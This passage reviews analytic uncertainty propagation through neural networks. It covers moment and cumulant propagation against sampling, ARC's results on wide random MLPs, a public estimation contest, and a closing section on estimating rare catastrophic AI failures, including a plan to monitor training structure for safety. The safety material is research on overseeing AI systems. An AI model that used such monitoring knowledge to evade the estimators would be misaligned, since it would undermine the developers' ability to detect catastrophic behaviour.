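| 2 weight draws | 2.0 | 77.6% | 2.8% | 25.7% |
| 4 weight draws | 4.0 | 78.1% | 2.2% | 27.4% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 2.2 | 78.4% | 3.1% | 25.5% |
| Method of Wieczorek and colleagues | 2.3 | 78.8% | 2.1% | 29.2% |

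The new method gives the best average results and takes about 60 percent as long as four draws. It roughly doubles memory use because it stores a variance for every weight and activation. Comparing it with two or four draws is fair when time is fixed, but so few draws can't show what the weight distribution implies. They were even less accurate than using the mean weights alone.

According to Wieczorek and colleagues, the tangent rules help so little with ranking because they leave every mean activation the same as in the ordinary network until the final layer. The researchers' own rules shift the means in every block. In tests that removed one component at a time, the normalisation rule mattered most. Without it, the share of questions answered at 1 percent error fell from 28.7 to 26.0 percent. Returning to the tangent rule for activation functions reduced the share only to 28.2 percent,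 but raised the ECE from 2.2 to 3.5 percent.

### What the scaling factors correct

Wieczorek and colleagues correct the errors that build up across layers by multiplying the propagated variances by the fitted factors mentioned earlier. They apply the factors before the activation functions and normalisation layers and at the logits, and choose them to maximise the probability of the correct answers on held-out data.

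These factors change the predictions as well as the final error bars. A ReLU whose pre-activation has mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a mean output of about 0.4σ, so multiplying the variance by 4 doubles that mean. Using a single factor at the output instead of one per layer reduced the share of questions answered from 28.7 to 26.4 percent. Without any factors, the ECE was 4.1 percent, compared with about 5.4 percent for the mean weights alone, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the fitted factors.

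If the propagated variances were accurate, the factors would be close to 1. At the logits, they were often above 100 for one task and below 0.1 for another, although both tasks used the same type of transformer. A fitted factor of 100 multiplies the calculated standard deviation by ten. The logit factors could partly compensate for those in earlier layers, so they don't measure the error directly, but such extreme values are hard to reconcile with accurate propagation.

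Good calibration after such a fit is weak evidence that the variance is accurate. If a single logit had a variance of 10 for every input, MacKay's moderated output would divide every logit by 2.2. This is the same operation as temperature scaling, which uses no variances and produces the rescaled logits in the table above. On one of the image-question benchmarks, temperature scaling had an ECE of 1.2 percent and the new propagation method had 1.3 percent. A variance formula that ignored the input could therefore score well. Training with a wrong variance formula can succeed for a similar reason, as described earlier.

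Ranking is a harder test because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change the order of the predictions in a two-class problem. Wieczorek and colleagues' gains in ranking suggest that their variances contain information about which answers are doubtful, but don't show that the variances are the right size.

The language-model test by Bergna and colleagues also measures ranking. They stored about 12 million pre-activations from Wikipedia articles for each LLaMA block they modified, then used the propagated uncertainty to distinguish new Wikipedia text from general web text. With enough stored points, this worked better than the best possible rescaling of the logits. But the task suits the method well, because the method measures distance from Wikipedia activations. For the main results, they also introduced the uncertainty near the end of the network, where it passes through little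 or no further attention.

A direct test would draw many sets of weights, run the whole transformer with each, and compare the mean and variance of the logits with the propagated values before fitting any factors. Wieczorek and colleagues made this kind of comparison for normalisation layers alone, and their rule agreed closely with sampling. But they sampled each layer's inputs from the independent Gaussians that their method had calculated. The test therefore checks the normalisation rule but not the variances that reach it, which the method had calculated after dropping correlations in earlier layers.

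## Higher-order propagation compared with sampling

The simple alternative to any analytic method is to use the same amount of computation to run random inputs through the network and average the results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with cumulant propagation, which extends moment matching beyond the covariance. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their internal workings.

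The test case is a fully connected ReLU network with n units in every layer, random weights and no biases. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate each output's mean for one set of weights, whereas the recursions used to choose initial weights average over all possible weights. A tangent at the mean input is useless here, because that input is zero and puts every ReLU at its kink.

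### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

The third cumulant of a quantity is the average cubed deviation from its mean, which measures skewness. The fourth is the average fourth power of the deviation, minus three times the squared variance, so it is zero for a Gaussian. Joint cumulants generalise the covariance, and for three units the joint third cumulant is the average product of their deviations.

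For example, if X is standard normal, ReLU(X) has mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326. Suppose a unit in the next layer sums 256 independent copies of ReLU(X), with weights of ±1/16 and random signs. The variance of the sum is still 0.341. Its third cumulant is the sum of 256 terms of ±0.326/16³, which mostly cancel and typically leave a magnitude of about 0.0013. The pre-activations in a wide random network are therefore close to Gaussian, and a few low-order cumulants describe most of their difference from a Gaussian.

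Cumulants pass easily through a weighted sum but not through an activation function. For that step, Wu and colleagues write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. When z is standard normal, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero. For a standard normal pre-activation, the expansion of the ReLU begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

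The constant is the mean output and 0.5 is the average slope. These three terms account for 0.330 of the total output variance, which is 0.341. A Taylor expansion at zero would fail because of the kink there, but the Hermite coefficients are averages over the whole distribution. Apart from factorials, these coefficients are the derivatives of the mean output in the covariance series of Wright and colleagues.

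### One layer at orders 1 and 2

The order of the algorithm, K, is the highest order of cumulant that it tracks in full. At order 1 it carries the mean of every unit and a single number, the average variance. One layer takes four steps:

1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix.
2. Calculate each pre-activation's variance as the average variance times the sum of that unit's squared weights.
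3. Treat each pre-activation as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its output exactly.
4. Keep the means, and replace the variances by their average.

Order 2 carries the full covariance matrix Σ, so the second step becomes WΣWᵀ. The output variances are again exact for Gaussian pre-activations. For the covariance between two different units, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of their pre-activations by both units' average slopes. This product is the first term of the covariance series.

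We can see the difference in the two-unit ReLU network from the earlier sections, now with independent standard normal inputs. Its output is y = 2 ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which we pass through one more ReLU.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of y | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| Variance of y | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.84 |
| Mean of ReLU(y) | 0.841 | 0.727 | 0.610 |

The mean of y is exact because only one hidden layer precedes it. First-order propagation overestimates the variance of y, which makes the mean after the second ReLU too high. Second-order propagation removes half of that error. Using the exact variance of y would only lower the second-order estimate of the mean to 0.720, so most of the remaining error comes from treating y as Gaussian. This assumption is poor because y is a sum of only two terms, and it would be much better for a sum of 256.

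### Order 3 and repeated indices

At order 3, the algorithm also tracks the joint third cumulants of all triples of units. In the linear step, it multiplies the tensor of third cumulants by the weight matrix along each of its three indices in turn. At the activation function, the main effect of a pre-activation's third cumulant κ₃ is to change the mean output by κ₃m‴/6, where m‴ is the third derivative of the mean output with respect to the pre-activation's mean.

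In the earlier example y = ReLU(h − 1), where h is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, moment matching gave y a mean of 0.046 instead of the true value of 0.083. Here κ₃ is 0.326 and m‴ is 0.709, so the correction is 0.039 and the estimate becomes 0.085.

Cumulants that involve the same unit more than once need special care. In a random network, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n. Each further term of the covariance series contains another factor of that size, so the terms the algorithm drops become negligible as the width grows. A unit's variance doesn't shrink this way. Using only the first term would therefore produce the 27 percent shortfall noted earlier for a ReLU at mean zero, whatever the width, and the error would carry over to the next layer.

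Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the outputs of two different units, then

κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ) = Cov(hᵢ², hⱼ) − 2E(hᵢ)Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ).

The right-hand side contains only covariances between different units, and a short expansion is accurate for these. The same approach gives the exact variances described above at order 2.

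Propagation to an odd order also tracks one quantity from the next order up. At order 3, this is the sum of the fourth cumulants whose indices form pairs, such as κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ, hⱼ), because these shrink no faster than third cumulants. At order 1, it is the average variance. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

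### The cost of a given accuracy

Sampling needs about 1/ε² draws for a mean squared error of ε², and each draw takes about n² operations, for a total of order n²/ε². Propagation to order K has a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, and the straightforward version takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. From order 3 on, Wu and colleagues can save a factor of n by storing the highest cumulants in a factorised form. The next table leaves out constants and the effect of depth.

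| Order | Mean squared error | Operations | Operations for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3, factorised | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4, factorised | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The main theorem covers every error level from order 1/n² down to any fixed power of 1/n. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, it guarantees a mean squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The larger advantage shown in the table at orders 3 and 4 applies only when the required error exactly matches one of the rows. Reaching an error slightly below 1/n² requires order 3, and the advantage is then only a factor of n.

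The guarantee concerns the average error over random weights as the width grows, so it doesn't give a minimum width for a particular network. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the proof doesn't cover it. Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended to ReLU with more work, and they tested the ReLU case experimentally.

The operation counts for order 2 and the factorised order 3 both grow as n³, but their constant factors matter at ordinary widths. With L hidden layers, the leading terms are 7n³L for order 2 and 30n³L² + 39n³L for order 3, so with four layers order 3 takes about 23 times as much computation.

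### Experiments on random ReLU networks

Wu and colleagues tested networks with up to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used the averages of about 17 billion draws as the true means. The comparison below counts the operations that the factorised algorithms and sampling needed to reach the same error at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times fewer operations |
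| 4 | About 10 to 100 times fewer, and over 100 in some cases |
| 8 | Still ahead at low orders, but behind at order 4 |

With four layers, the analytic methods outperformed sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. GELU and tanh gave similar results. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

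The algorithms did poorly in narrow networks, where raising the order could increase the error. They also lose accuracy as networks get deeper, while sampling doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ for depth L, width n and order K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by 4 at order 2 and by 8 at order 3.

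Operation counts also make the analytic methods look faster than they are in current software. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, these methods were still faster than sampling on a graphics processor with two hidden layers, but they often took longer overall. Wu and colleagues attribute the longer times largely to unoptimised code.

**Rare events.** To test estimates of small probabilities, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold unit that outputs 1 when its pre-activation exceeds 3, so its mean is the probability of a rare event. They compared order-3 propagation with sampling on 205 random networks with 256 units per layer. Sampling used 5,695 draws, which took the same amount of computation as order-3 propagation.

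With N = 5,695 draws, sampling is nearly useless for estimating a probability p well below 1/N. Its relative error is about 1/√(Np), which is 1,000 percent when p is a hundredth of 1/N, or about 2 in a million. At that probability, most runs would produce no events and estimate zero, while the rest would overestimate p at least a hundredfold. Order-3 propagation had a relative error below 30 percent at the same probability, and it remained better than every alternative until p was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

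One alternative used the draws only to estimate the mean and variance of the last pre-activation, then calculated the tail of the matching Gaussian. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the draws. It did better than the first but worse than order-3 propagation, so the third cumulant helps, and propagation computes it more accurately than sampling does.

The propagated estimates are differentiable, so they can also be used for training. Wu and colleagues used them for distillation, training a "student" network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random "teacher" with 16. They treated the pair as one large network and used order-2 propagation to calculate the expected squared difference between the outputs. This took about as much computation as ordinary training with 36 random inputs per step.

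The analytic version worked, but slightly less efficiently. One possible reason is that the error guarantees hold for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Another possible reason is that propagation errors are systematic, so they keep pushing the weights in the same wrong direction, whereas sampling errors change at every step and partly cancel during training.

For the uses in earlier sections, the requirement of random weights is the most restrictive condition. Sensor noise often has a known, roughly Gaussian distribution, but the network that receives it has been trained, so its weights are not random. Order 2 can still be accurate on a trained network, as it was on the digit classifier of Wright and colleagues, but no theorem gives the rate at which the error falls. If the inputs are a collection of photographs instead of draws from a known distribution,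 the method also lacks the input cumulants it starts from.

### A public contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Contestants had to estimate the means of the last layer of a random ReLU network and could use any method, including sampling. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, existing analytic methods break down as networks get deeper, but the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

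AIcrowd counted the operations each entry used and multiplied the entry's mean squared error by its share of the budget, subject to a minimum share. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the second used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units. In each phase, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, and that the organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant describes starting with covariance propagation, which scored worse than plain Monte Carlo, and then building a sampler that scored 23 times better.

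Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, also reported that sampling had lower raw error. ARC's order-2 algorithm had a mean squared error of 63 millionths, compared with 1.6 millionths for Henry's own sampler. To find out why, Henry gave the last layer the true means and covariances of its inputs, and the error from that layer alone was only 1.2 millionths. The Gaussian approximation was therefore adequate for one layer, and the large error came from accumulation over all 32 layers.

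Henry then corrected one part of the calculation at every layer and left the rest alone.

| Quantities reset to their true values | Final squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Means | 1.6 |
| Variances | 180 |
| Full covariance | 100 |

Correcting the covariances made the result worse because their errors had partly cancelled the errors in the means. For the same reason, a correction that improves a single layer can harm the whole calculation. Henry reduced the error about eightfold by fitting corrections to the algorithm's running output, but the sampler was still much more accurate.

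The size of the budget also favoured sampling. Order 2 uses only about 1.4 percent of the first-phase budget, by Wu and colleagues' operation count. If sampling error is inversely proportional to computation, Henry's sampler would have an error of about 115 millionths with the same amount of computation, nearly twice that of order 2. But a sampler can use the rest of the budget to reduce its error, while order 2 has to move to a higher order. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, reports that order 3 reduced the error 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable.

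Another entrant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, gives the ratio of an analytic method's squared error to that of matched Monte Carlo runs. A ratio below 1 means the analytic method had the smaller squared error.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
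| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The first-phase networks were almost exactly at the break-even point with plain Monte Carlo, but the leading samplers were more efficient than plain Monte Carlo.

Analytic estimates can also improve a sampler. An entrant in the survey compared the average activations of the sampled runs at layer 6 with their propagated means, used the difference to predict the error in the final layer, and subtracted that prediction. This reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4. Any bias in the propagated means passes into the result, so the gain depends on their accuracy.

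In the second phase, cumulant methods overtook sampling. 504aldo, a one-person team ranked about tenth in September, estimated in *Everything we tried* that sampling with the full budget had an error of about 1.2 millionths. The last column below scales that figure to the share of the budget each analytic method used.

| Method | Share of budget | Squared error (millionths) | Sampling at equal cost |
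|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 2.4% | 3.9 | 51 |
| Order 3 with approximate fourth cumulants | 25% | 0.021 | 4.8 |

Order 2 is again better than sampling with equal computation and worse than sampling with the full compute budget. Order 3 is far better than sampling in both comparisons, but the published factorised algorithm, which stores the third cumulants as separate contributions from each ReLU layer, would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit the budget, then halved the error with almost no extra computation by approximating most of the fourth-cumulant terms as a multiple of the covariance. Compressing the contributions of older layers later reduced the computation further. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the code under 504aldo's direction.

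Attempts to simplify the method further show that a deep network needs information from more than the four most recent layers. Keeping only those layers' contributions raised the error to about one millionth, little better than sampling. The leading entry in September was more accurate than 504aldo's and used only 16 percent of the budget.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in these estimates because of AI safety. A developer may want to know how often a system would do something catastrophic, but testing may never produce an example if the event is rare enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a system's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ draws,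 but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

The same article proposes a "matching sampling principle", under which an analytic estimator, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC also conjectured a stronger version, in which the analytic estimator is always better by at least a logarithmic factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model disproved the stronger version with a counterexample, which leaves the original principle open. They still found such a speed-up for several particular problems, including the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators.

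Applying these methods to a trained network requires first finding the network's structure. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to monitor training, record the structure it adds to the network, and give that record to the estimator as advice. The developer would then train the network to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe. ARC has not yet demonstrated this plan.

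A small example shows why low-order cumulants are not enough. Suppose a trained network fails only when 20 independent inputs, each positive with probability 1/2, are all positive. It detects this by adding the outputs of 20 threshold units and checking whether the sum exceeds 19.5. The true probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The sum has mean 10 and variance 5, so a Gaussian approximation gives about 11 in a million. Adding the third cumulant doesn't change the estimate, because the distribution is symmetric and so its third cumulant is zero. An estimator that used the independence of the 20 conditions could multiply their probabilities instead.
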